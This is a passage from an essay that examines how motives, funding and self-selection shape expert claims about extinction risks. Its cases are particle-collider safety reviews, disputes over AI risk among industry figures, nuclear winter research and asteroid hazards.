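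Kent thought that the CERN theorists' limit on the risk was not low enough. British rules for radioactive waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from an accident that would kill everyone gives a maximum risk of about 1 in a million billion a year. The theorists' limit was two million times higher, but it was only a fifth of Kent's figure for the yearly chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth. That comparison helps to keep the danger in proportion, although people do not choose to run the asteroid risk. Kent also accepted that the benefits of physics might justify running some risk, but said that this was different from calling the risk negligible.

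After Kent complained, the Brookhaven panel refined its calculations, which lowered its most cautious limit on the risk to 1 in 100,000. The panel also removed the reassuring descriptions, said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and based its argument on the theory. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

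Both groups' mistakes made the collider sound safer, which is what we would expect if their interests had influenced them. But two papers are a small sample, and physicists with no training in risk analysis might have made the same mistakes about a collider they had no stake in. Kent suspected that the mistakes came from confusion. The panel also corrected its paper, which counts in its favour, but the laboratory's failure to publicise the correction is harder to excuse.

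### Black holes and the people who ruled them out

The next dispute was over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, and whether it could create a black hole that would swallow the planet. The lawyer Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), traced how the safety argument changed:

| Year | Argument for safety | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future will be powerful enough to make a black hole | In 2001, theorists calculated that the LHC could make them if space has extra dimensions |
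| 2003 | Any black hole will evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed | In 2004, William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes do this |
| 2008 | Cosmic rays would already have made any dangerous black holes, and dense stars have survived | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed it within weeks |

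Martin had noticed the same pattern among people who believed nuclear war would cause human extinction, who kept their conclusion while their reasons for it changed. In both cases the pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it can have an innocent explanation. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

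*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), prepared for CERN, sets out the argument from cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, about a billion.

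On its own, the Earth's survival would be only modest reassurance. If 100,000 programmes have done no harm, the risk from another is, with 95% confidence, below about 1 in 33,000. The Sun's survival lowers that limit to about 1 in 330 million.

Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from the LHC's, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever it creates keeps moving very fast, so a tiny black hole with no electric charge might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on and could create a black hole that is almost at rest. Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop fast-moving black holes. They identified eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If such black holes were dangerous, all eight should have been destroyed. Johnson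 pointed out that the observations of five of them came from a single paper.

Johnson was more concerned about who had done the work. Mangano was one of five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review. Four of them listed CERN as their employer, and the fifth did too in the first version. The review relied on a paper Mangano had written with Giddings, who had already obtained a visiting position at CERN. Johnson wrote that there would be an enormous scandal if a drug company took a product to market on the word of five employees.

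Johnson also thought that physicists with private doubts had nothing to gain by speaking up. If they raised the alarm and nothing happened, their colleagues would laugh at them. If they stopped the project, nobody would know whether they had been right, and everyone would blame them for ruining it. If they were right but nobody listened, they would soon die along with everyone else. This explains why doubters might keep quiet, but Johnson did not show that there were any. He emphasized a talk at which John Ellis, who co-wrote the review, asked who believed that tiny black holes would be stable and reminded the audience that he was holding a laser pointer. Johnson took this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, though Ellis was laughing when he said it.

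The best evidence that CERN overstated its case is that the claims became stronger as the findings passed up the organisation, without any new evidence. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The review that relied on their work said there was "no conceivable danger", and the committee that endorsed the review said the review excluded "any possibility" of danger.

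According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Ellis told *Physics World* that there had been no scientific motivation for CERN's safety reviews and that they were a "foregone conclusion". Critics can read this as an admission that CERN had made up its mind in advance, but someone who thought the physics was already settled would say the same. Defenders of the LHC also asked why physicists would risk destroying the Earth when they love their own children. Johnson answered that the worry was that physicists might accept a small risk that other people would refuse, not that they wanted a disaster. The Brookhaven panel's "comfortable margin" was an example.

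Johnson also imagined a physicist telling critics to point out a mistake if they could find one. He thought this fair in a debate among scientists, but not when the public has to decide whether to trust a paper that very few people can check. Plaga tried to point one out, and Giddings and Mangano posted a reply to one of his two main arguments within 19 days. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist with little standing in particle physics, got less attention. He calculated that the LHC might destroy the world slightly more than five years after its first full-energy collisions. Collisions at close to full energy began in 2015, so the Earth's survival so far counts against his estimate. It can't rule out slower disasters, however. In one scenario, Giddings and Mangano calculated that a stable black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, which is why they needed evidence from white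 dwarfs.

Johnson's own account is not entirely fair. He wrote that the 2008 review had retreated almost entirely from the argument that black holes evaporate, but the review still includes that argument and adds one based on cosmic rays in case the first is wrong. Critics can also become attached to a thesis, though Johnson had no stake in defending a collider and admitted that the odds of disaster seemed quite slim.

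The reviewers did have a conflict of interest, and some of their language was stronger than their evidence supported, but neither fact shows that the LHC was dangerous. Kent, who made the most damaging criticisms of the RHIC papers, wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that he was not arguing that the risk was too large. He wanted one team to make the case for safety and another to play devil's advocate. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed an experiment, since it is easier to be strict before a machine is built.

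### Accusing AI companies of opposite things

Nearly all the experts with a stake in the colliders offered reassurance. In the dispute over AI, some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology, and critics accuse these people of both exaggerating the danger and hiding it.

In June 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie in an interview the following month and said he wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety measures. In October, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that suited it. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most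 important customers, and that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Huang said on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 that chief executives who ask governments for more regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions.

Amodei's reply weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small competitors. He could still have had a commercial motive, because a company can also benefit from seeming more responsible than its large rivals. But if a conflict of interest were enough to dismiss a claim, we would also have to dismiss the claims of Huang, who sells the chips that AI companies buy, and Sacks, who was a technology investor.

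Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the opposite accusation. He told CBS News in April 2025 that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any, and that they should devote far more of their computing power to safety, perhaps a third. CBS asked the companies how much they devoted to it. They said safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, but none gave a figure.

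Campaigners face suspicion about their funding too. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the California law, revealed that OpenAI had sent him a legal demand for documents. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, was suing OpenAI, and Encode had sided with him on one issue. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was reasonable to ask who funded a group that had involved itself in the case. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. Even if he had, the money could have made the group more prominent without changing what its members believed.

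Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, show how large a part such accusations play in discussions of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made between 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these and had no reservations about 196. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

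Both sides made claims about motive. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety, partly because researchers and institutions found the risks too unsettling to face. Four argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or draws attention away from more concrete problems, and the catalogue lists under the same heading the point that people can use such fear to control regulation. One speaker attributed the fear to status anxiety, arguing that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and so feel threatened by a machine that might be cleverer.

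These explanations are as untested as Martin's. If the one about status were right, we would expect the most eminent researchers to worry the most, but Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagree completely about the danger. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say may not match their private reasoning.

Claims about motive were also rare. The three groups above contain 11 of the 216 arguments in the catalogue on existential risk, or about 5%. When an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other, about two-thirds of their basic disagreements were about forecasts or about cause and effect, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Only 11% were about values. Explaining the dispute by greed or fear therefore doesn't address most of what the two sides disagree about.

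The same data allow a rough test of whether industry tends to exaggerate the danger or play it down. Across all AI topics, from education to extinction, the reported coefficients imply that industry leaders' odds of reaching an optimistic rather than a pessimistic conclusion were about 2.2 times those of academics. After adjusting for topic, the figure was about 2.8. This fits the accusation that industry plays down the danger better than the accusation that it exaggerates. But the optimism may have nothing to do with profit, because people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to start companies that build it. A general tendency towards optimism is also weak evidence about whether one company is exaggerating one particular risk.

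### Warnings that cost something

Warnings are easy to make, and a company may benefit from one that brings it publicity. One might therefore give more weight to a warning when the speaker loses money, a job or a product by making it.

An action is good evidence of belief if people who lack the belief would rarely take it, which is why an action that costs money can be better evidence than a speech. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of executives who believe their product is dangerous would say so in a speech, and so would 60% of those who don't believe it but see an advantage in sounding worried. Believers would then be only 1.5 times as likely as the others to give the speech. If 30% of the believers but only 3% of the others would withhold a profitable product, believers would be 10 times as likely to withhold it.

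Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company gives up much by withholding a product. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. It had little to sell at the time, so the delay lost it little revenue, and the announcement drew a great deal of attention. A delay is more convincing evidence of concern when customers are waiting to pay and could go to a rival. Even then, a company might withhold a product because it works badly, costs too much to run or could lead to lawsuits.

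Individuals sometimes act more obviously against their financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. It is very hard to believe that he made up that figure for personal gain.

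But a sincere belief can still be wrong. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected the world to end in October. Kokotajlo's estimate is worth taking seriously because he knew far more about AI than the Millerites knew about the end of the world, not because of his sacrifice.

Making a sacrifice may also strengthen the belief behind it. Johnson applied to CERN the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that the harder a decision is to reverse, the more they need reassurance that it was right. Johnson thought that physicists who had given much of their careers to the LHC would find it painful to admit that it might be dangerous. Someone who has given up a career to warn about AI might find it just as painful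 to admit that AI could be safe. The beliefs such people held before their sacrifice are therefore better evidence than their certainty afterwards.

The risk of speaking out also affects how we should interpret silence. When OpenAI's demand to Encode became public, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote that it didn't seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. If employees expect that a mild remark about a legal tactic could end their careers, we can't conclude from the silence of others that they have no worries. The same goes for Johnson's physicists, though we would also expect them to be silent if they had no doubts.

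### Who joins and who turns up

Even if nobody changes their opinion for money or status, a group's opinion can mislead because of who belongs to it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about AI that he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, before the talk, the audience answered a version of a question about extinction or disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%.

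The obvious explanation is that people who choose to spend an evening at a talk with that title are already worried. A second comparison supports this. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked the same question in 2024. But the two groups differed in other ways, since only 4 of the 89 people who completed both surveys were undergraduates, while 13 were retired and 45 worked outside academia.

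Kestin and Soares give other possible reasons for the gap with the researchers. They asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, an assumption missing from the researchers' survey. They also offered seven ranges instead of letting people write any number, and how people are asked for a probability can change their answers enormously. AI had advanced a great deal in the two years or more between the surveys. The researchers were also a self-selected group. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid careers building it, which would make the researchers' median too low as a guide to what well-informed people think. Soares has an interest in that last explanation because he runs an institute that warns about AI, but his interest doesn't make it less plausible.

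The audience's answers also suggest that worry does not come simply from knowing more. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who had read little. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had known only a little beforehand changed their estimates most, by about 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Some of the increase may have come from social pressure, though the survey was anonymous. The increase of about 6 points is small compared with the 34-point gap between the audience's average before the talk and the researchers' average of 16%.

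Self-selection can change a profession in the same way. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 science graduates are seriously worried about some technology, and that 2% of the worried ones take jobs studying its dangers, compared with 0.1% of the others. The new field will have about 20 members, half of them worried, although only 5% of the graduates were. The worried specialists were already worried when they took the jobs, but if a journalist reports that half of all specialists are worried, readers will assume that they learned something alarming at work.

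Because of self-selection, we can't judge the evidence of danger by counting worried specialists. They may still be right, since they may have chosen the job after finding good evidence. To find out how the work itself changes people's beliefs, researchers would have to record what newcomers believe on their first day and ask them again years later. They would also have to follow the people who leave, because the average level of worry among a company's staff can fall just from the most worried ones resigning.

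## What later evidence showed about nuclear winter and asteroids

Later evidence seldom settles arguments about extinction, but in two disputes scientists learned enough to check some of each side's claims. One was over nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The other was over whether asteroids were a serious danger or a pretext for putting weapons in space. In both, people accused their opponents of letting politics or self-interest distort the facts.

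### An argument within the peace movement

Martin's 1982 article cited the first paper on the smoke, by Paul Crutzen and John Birks. That December, in *The global health effects of nuclear war*, Martin (1982) wrote that fires might cut sunlight in the middle of the northern hemisphere by 90% or more for a few months. A year later, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the climate calculations that made nuclear winter famous.

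Martin did not change his mind about extinction. In May 1984, he wrote that the cold and dark might kill several hundred million people on top of those killed by the bombs, but that places near the equator, such as India, would probably escape significant harm. He also complained that the new studies concentrated on worst cases. Nobody seemed to have asked whether survivors could move to the milder coasts, or stretch food supplies by eating grain instead of feeding it to cattle.

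Pittock replied that September in the same newsletter, which Scientists Against Nuclear Arms published for its members. In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, Pittock (1984) thought that smoke would spread to the tropics within weeks and probably bring months of freezing temperatures to the people least able to withstand them. He expected the effects to last for years. He thought the coasts would not be safe either, because the contrast between freezing land and warmer sea would cause violent storms. He added that nobody had enough grain stored to feed a couple of billion survivors for a year or two, whatever they did with their cattle.

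Pittock also defended the people who had feared extinction in the 1950s, a fear Martin thought had almost no scientific basis. Pittock wrote that the superpowers probably had enough weapons by the middle of that decade to cause a climatic disaster, so the public's gut feelings had been a better guide than the scientists, who did not yet know about the smoke. This defence is weak because people were afraid of fallout, and it was mostly luck that their fear turned out to be justified for a reason nobody had thought of. But it does count against anyone who had taken the lack of a known mechanism as proof of safety.

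Pittock then explained Martin's beliefs by unconscious motives, as Martin had explained other people's. He accused Martin of having "biased the evidence on the effects of nuclear war to fit his psychological theory" and urged him to work through his "psychological denial". Pittock agreed that most people felt helpless, but thought they needed to feel threatened or angry as well as hopeful before they would act.

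Martin said little about the physics in his reply. He called the technical points secondary and said that he and Pittock really disagreed about politics. Pittock thought it was enough to show that nobody could rule out extinction, because a risk of extinction would make nuclear deterrence unacceptable to any rational person. Martin wanted activists to prepare for repression during a nuclear crisis or after a war, so he only needed to show that extinction was not certain. Someone who thinks a major war would have a 5% chance of killing everyone can accept both claims.

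Martin used the Australian government as an example to show that the facts did not determine policy. It accepted that a nuclear war might destroy the world, then used nuclear winter as an argument for keeping American military bases in Australia. The example is a good one, but it doesn't make the physics secondary. Anyone preparing for the aftermath of a war needs to know whether smoke would cause famine in India, and Martin himself was asking activists to prepare.

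He also warned that a movement relying on the threat of extinction would be in trouble if scientists later found they had overestimated it, as they soon did.

### A milder winter

Sagan and his colleagues had calculated that continental interiors might cool by 30 to 35°C. *Climate and Smoke*, their 1990 reappraisal, describes these figures as first-order estimates. The calculations treated land and ocean separately and assumed annual average sunlight, so they could not properly represent the warmth that winds carry inland from the sea. In the same issue of *Science* as the original calculations, a group of biologists led by Paul Ehrlich, with Sagan as a co-author, wrote that a large war might change the environment so much that nobody could exclude human extinction.

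In 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model, which included the moderating effect of the oceans, produced much less cooling. They concluded that a global apocalypse was extremely unlikely, though they still expected changes in the climate to do serious harm. Some people began to call this milder outcome a "nuclear autumn".

Larger reviews in the 1980s were less reassuring than that phrase suggests. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), a history of the dispute, concludes that they weakened the most extreme forecasts but still supported the idea of catastrophic global cooling. In 1988 the United Nations accepted a study of the subject without dissent. *Nuclear Winter*, a letter in The Scientist, concluded from this, much too optimistically, that the ideological debate was over.

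The reappraisals therefore supported Martin on extinction but not on the number of deaths. A summer 10°C too cold can kill a harvest as thoroughly as one 30°C too cold. Anyone who heard "autumn" and concluded that the danger had passed made the reverse of the mistake Martin had warned of, by treating everything short of extinction as tolerable.

### The accusations against Sagan

Sagan campaigned openly for disarmament. He described nuclear winter in the popular magazine *Parade* in October 1983, nearly two months before the scientific paper appeared, and works such as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) objected to this order. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, called him a "propagandizer". In a 1986 article reproduced in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), the physicist Russell Seitz declared the theory dead from a "notorious lack of scientific integrity".

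The critics had interests too. Ross points out that some of the most hostile critics came from Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons and stood to gain from the military spending that nuclear winter called into question. According to The New Yorker's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), sceptics of nuclear winter also created institutions that later challenged the science of global warming.

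Sagan's first estimates were too severe, which fits the accusation that he exaggerated. But they came from a crude model, and people without political aims would have got the same figures from it. To show fraud, the critics needed evidence that Sagan and his colleagues knew the figures were wrong or had chosen their assumptions to get a frightening result. Pittock thought most of the assumptions in the early papers were too mild, especially those about how high the smoke would rise and how long it would last. Teller's scientific position was more moderate than his insults. He did not deny that a war could cool the climate, but thought there was too much uncertainty to know.

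Sagan made a worse forecast in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. He warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Persian Gulf at noon and cooled the region, but little of it reached the upper atmosphere and the harvests survived. Sagan later admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

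The height matters because rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while smoke in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. The enormous fires in Kuwait didn't send smoke that high, but forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did. Sunlight heated the dark smoke, making it rise further, and it circled the world for many months. Researchers who believe in nuclear winter rely on this process. But the forest fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and even the smallest war in recent famine estimates would put 250 times as much there.

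### How many people might starve

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists and some younger ones began to use modern climate models. They also studied smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. In 2022, a team combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food by the end of the second year after a war:

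| Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Left without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. Its explosions total 440 megatons, less than a tenth of the 6,500 in Martin's overkill calculation. But because of the famine, it would kill far more people than he expected a full-scale war to kill. Crops would provide about 90% fewer calories three or four years after the war.

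These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that would otherwise go to livestock. In the India–Pakistan wars, there would be enough for everyone, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared it equally around the world. After the largest war, eliminating household waste would reduce the number of people without food only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

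The team used population figures from 2010, when the countries it studied had 6.7 billion people. Subtracting those killed directly and those left without food leaves about a billion alive after the largest war. People would be most likely to survive in Australia and New Zealand. Without trade, wheat would provide almost half of Australians' calories, and in the models it grows there about as well after a war as before, or better.

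A billion survivors is far from extinction. The estimate leaves out radiation and fighting over food, and it assumes that governments distribute their food as efficiently as possible, so the real number could be much lower. But even if only one in a hundred of these people lived, 10 million would remain.

### The weapons laboratories and the National Academies

The main scientific objection is that much less soot might reach the stratosphere. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to cause lasting cooling. Three of the researchers who had warned of such cooling replied that the team had modelled a place with too little to burn. The two groups largely agree about what soot would do in the stratosphere, so better knowledge of how cities burn could settle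 much of the argument.

Ross observes that the two sides still divide largely by employer, as they did in the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually find severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. He thinks the laboratories doubt it because of their interest in nuclear weapons, and he criticises them for not working with the university scientists. But he was writing for a magazine published by the Arms Control Association, and readers who reject the laboratories' findings because of who pays for them would have to be equally suspicious of his article.

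In 2021, Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found large uncertainties at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and judged them greatest for the fires and for how people and societies would respond. It did no modelling of its own, did not estimate how many people would die, and left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task.

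Some of the committee's criticisms suggest that earlier researchers assumed wars that were too large. Many had studied wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. Some also assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals, while the committee thought about half was more likely. The largest of the committee's own four scenarios has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the worst of the famine estimates. If soot increased in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes, which is between the last two rows of the table above. If the famine models are right, that would still leave billions of people without food.

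The agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for the review. If the funding had determined the result, we might have expected the committee to dismiss nuclear winter, but it did not. An emphasis on uncertainty does suit the laboratories, and Teller also emphasized it 40 years earlier. But the committee gave detailed reasons for its emphasis, which researchers can check without knowing who paid. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

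### How Martin's and Pittock's claims have fared

| Question | Martin | Pittock | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would the effects last? | A few months | Years | About a decade, and worst in the first few years |
| How many would starve? | Up to several hundred million | No figure, but far more than could find food | From 255 million to 5.3 billion, if enough soot rises |
| Would India suffer? | Probably not much | Yes, probably months of frost | Crops fall by less than 10% in one smaller war, but most countries face famine after the largest |
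| Would eating grain instead of meat help? | Yes | Hardly | A great deal after smaller wars, very little after the largest |
| Was ozone loss still a danger? | Not enough to threaten humanity | Smoke might make it worse | Smoke and nitrogen oxides would both destroy ozone |
| Could everyone die? | Little evidence for it | A real possibility | No model has shown it, but nobody has ruled it out |

Later evidence favored Pittock on most of the physical questions, though the findings on famine still depend on how high the soot would rise, which is disputed. It favored Martin on extinction. He was also right that the scientists had neglected how people might adapt, which turned out to matter a great deal in the smaller wars.

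If the famine estimates are roughly correct, Martin understated the deaths by a factor of nearly six. His figures for direct and indirect deaths add up to perhaps a billion, compared with an estimated 5.7 billion after the largest modern war. Population growth accounts for less than half of the difference. Readers might reasonably have trusted Martin more because he was a peace activist correcting exaggeration on his own side, but he made a large mistake in the other direction.

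Pittock and Martin also made political predictions, and neither was quite right. Pittock expected nuclear winter to make deterrence indefensible, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of nuclear weapons. Martin doubted that nuclear winter would influence leaders at all, but Ross reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took it much more seriously than the Reagan administration did.

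### Laughing at asteroids

Few people worried about asteroids before 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that one had killed off the dinosaurs. The danger turned out to resemble nuclear winter, because dust from a large enough impact would chill the whole planet. Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Brian Toon, one of Sagan's co-authors, calculated how large the asteroid would have to be, using much the same software as for nuclear winter.

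In 1990, Congress told NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on stopping them. A congressional aide told Time's *Look Out* in early 1993 that the subject had "a high giggle factor" at first. Simon Worden, an American general who took the danger seriously, complained to audiences that people told him a threat that came every 50 million years could wait.

The people who laughed at asteroid risk had a point about the largest asteroids. If one hits every 50 million years on average, the chance in any century is 1 in 500,000, and almost everyone has more urgent worries. But smaller asteroids that could still kill a large part of humanity hit far more often, and ridicule did not help anyone find out how often.

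In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. People usually date the change in attitude to these impacts, and Morrison wrote in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (2005) that the hazard had become widely recognised only within the previous decade. But the ridicule had started to fade earlier. *Time* reported that the giggling in Congress had stopped by early 1993, shortly after astronomers briefly feared that the comet Swift–Tuttle might hit the Earth in 2126.

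Neither comet provided much new evidence about the risk to the Earth. The forecast for Swift–Tuttle was wrong, and the other comet hit Jupiter, which far more objects hit because it is much larger than the Earth and has much stronger gravity. But the comets gave people a vivid example of the risk, which in this case moved opinion in roughly the right direction.

### Missiles against rocks the size of a truck

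The second NASA workshop took place at Los Alamos in January 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when weapons scientists had reason to worry about their jobs. Morrison, an astronomer who had led the first workshop, writes that the weapons scientists arrived with plans for shooting down asteroids only four metres wide (Morrison 2003). They had taken the idea from *Cosmic Bombardment II*, a report written at Livermore (Wood, Hyde and Ishikawa 1990). Lowell Wood believed that an asteroid at least that wide reached the ground with explosive force about once a year, and that these impacts killed an average of hundreds of people annually.

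This could not be true, because hundreds of deaths a year would add up to tens of thousands in a century, and nobody had noticed them. The astronomers explained that asteroids this small break up in the atmosphere, but speaker after speaker kept presenting ways to destroy them. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about the size of a nuclear missile. Teller, who supported Wood at first, suggested building a bomb a million times as powerful as any yet made for use against the largest asteroids.

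Time soon reported that some participants had accused scientists from Star Wars, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, of using asteroids to save their jobs. In *Colliding Worlds*, Mellor (2007) later made a broader accusation that included the astronomers. She argued that they had promoted the threat through stories in which technology saves the world, and that these stories drew them towards the weapons scientists and helped make space weapons seem legitimate.

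The astronomers also had an interest of their own. They wanted six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run. Their recommendation fits Mellor's argument, as does the weapons scientists' recommendation of weapons. But the astronomers' plan was less self-serving because telescopes, unlike missiles on a launch pad, could show that the danger was smaller than the astronomers had said.

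By Morrison's account, the astronomers also disagreed openly with the weapons scientists. Within months, Teller had accepted that small asteroids were not a problem and that a survey should come first, but he still wanted to practise on real asteroids with nuclear explosives. At a meeting in Sicily in 1993, nearly everyone else opposed him, including Worden. The final statement recorded that "many" of those present thought such tests could wait.

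### What the telescopes found

In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. One of the most productive searches was LINEAR, which used telescopes that the US Air Force had helped to develop. As spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002) notes, the Air Force also paid for it. The surveys and a NASA space telescope called WISE changed the estimates a great deal:

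| | Early 1990s | 2010–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km wide | About 100 found and 2,000 thought to be undiscovered | About 980, of which more than 90% had been found |
| Asteroids over 100 m wide | About 300,000 | About 20,000 |
| A person's lifetime risk of dying in an impact | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in a million |

Morrison and his colleague Clark Chapman published the first figure for the lifetime risk in 1994, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250,000. The second comes from a 2010 estimate by the US National Research Council that impacts kill an average of 91 people a year. Rare disasters account for most of that long-run average, and in most years impacts kill nobody. The two estimates also differ in their assumptions, so the surveys don't account for all of the fiftyfold fall.

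Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually tell that it won't hit the Earth for at least a century. Only undiscovered asteroids then count towards the estimated risk, although finding an asteroid does not make it any less dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would hit in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Because astronomers had found about 95% of them and none was on course to hit, he put the chance for the next century at 1 in 120,000.

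Even among those asteroids, most would not cause extinction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Want to Be Ready to Block Asteroid* (2004), Morrison put the deaths from a huge impact at 1.5 billion, less than a quarter of the world's population at the time. The asteroids most likely to cause extinction are at least 10 kilometres wide. Ord thought astronomers had found nearly all of them, and put the chance of one hitting Earth in the next century below 1 in 150 million.

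The surveys do not cover every impact risk. Comets from the outer solar system can appear only months before they arrive, and ground-based telescopes have trouble detecting small, dark asteroids. Dreier (2023) reports that a planned space telescope should find more near-Earth objects in ten years than astronomers had found in the previous 50. In 2022, NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Sagan had worried that people might use such methods to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, a danger that surveys cannot measure.

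People who laughed at the asteroid hazard in 1990 were mistaken, even though modern estimates of the risk are low and the asteroids turned out not to be heading for Earth. In 1990 nobody knew where about 95% of the large asteroids were, and Johnson (1995), in *Preparing for Planetary Defense*, still called the threat "largely uncharacterized". A risk of 1 in 20,000 was a reasonable estimate from what astronomers knew in 1994, and 1 in a million became reasonable later because they had searched for the asteroids.

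### Whether motives pointed to the right side

Sagan and Teller took part in both disputes, and knowing their politics would have helped predict their positions. Sagan opposed nuclear weapons and warned about nuclear winter, while Teller supported the weapons and stressed the uncertainty about nuclear winter. They agreed that asteroids were a real danger. Teller saw this as a reason to develop bigger bombs. Sagan saw it as a reason to explore space, though he feared that people might misuse the power to move asteroids.

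Sagan and Teller were each right on some points and wrong on others, so their politics would have been little help in guessing who was right. If the newer models hold up, Sagan was right that smoke could cause a global disaster, but he was wrong about how cold it would get and about the effects of the Kuwait oil fires. Teller was right about the uncertainty and right that asteroids deserved attention, but at first he supported plans to shoot down rocks that would have broken up by themselves.

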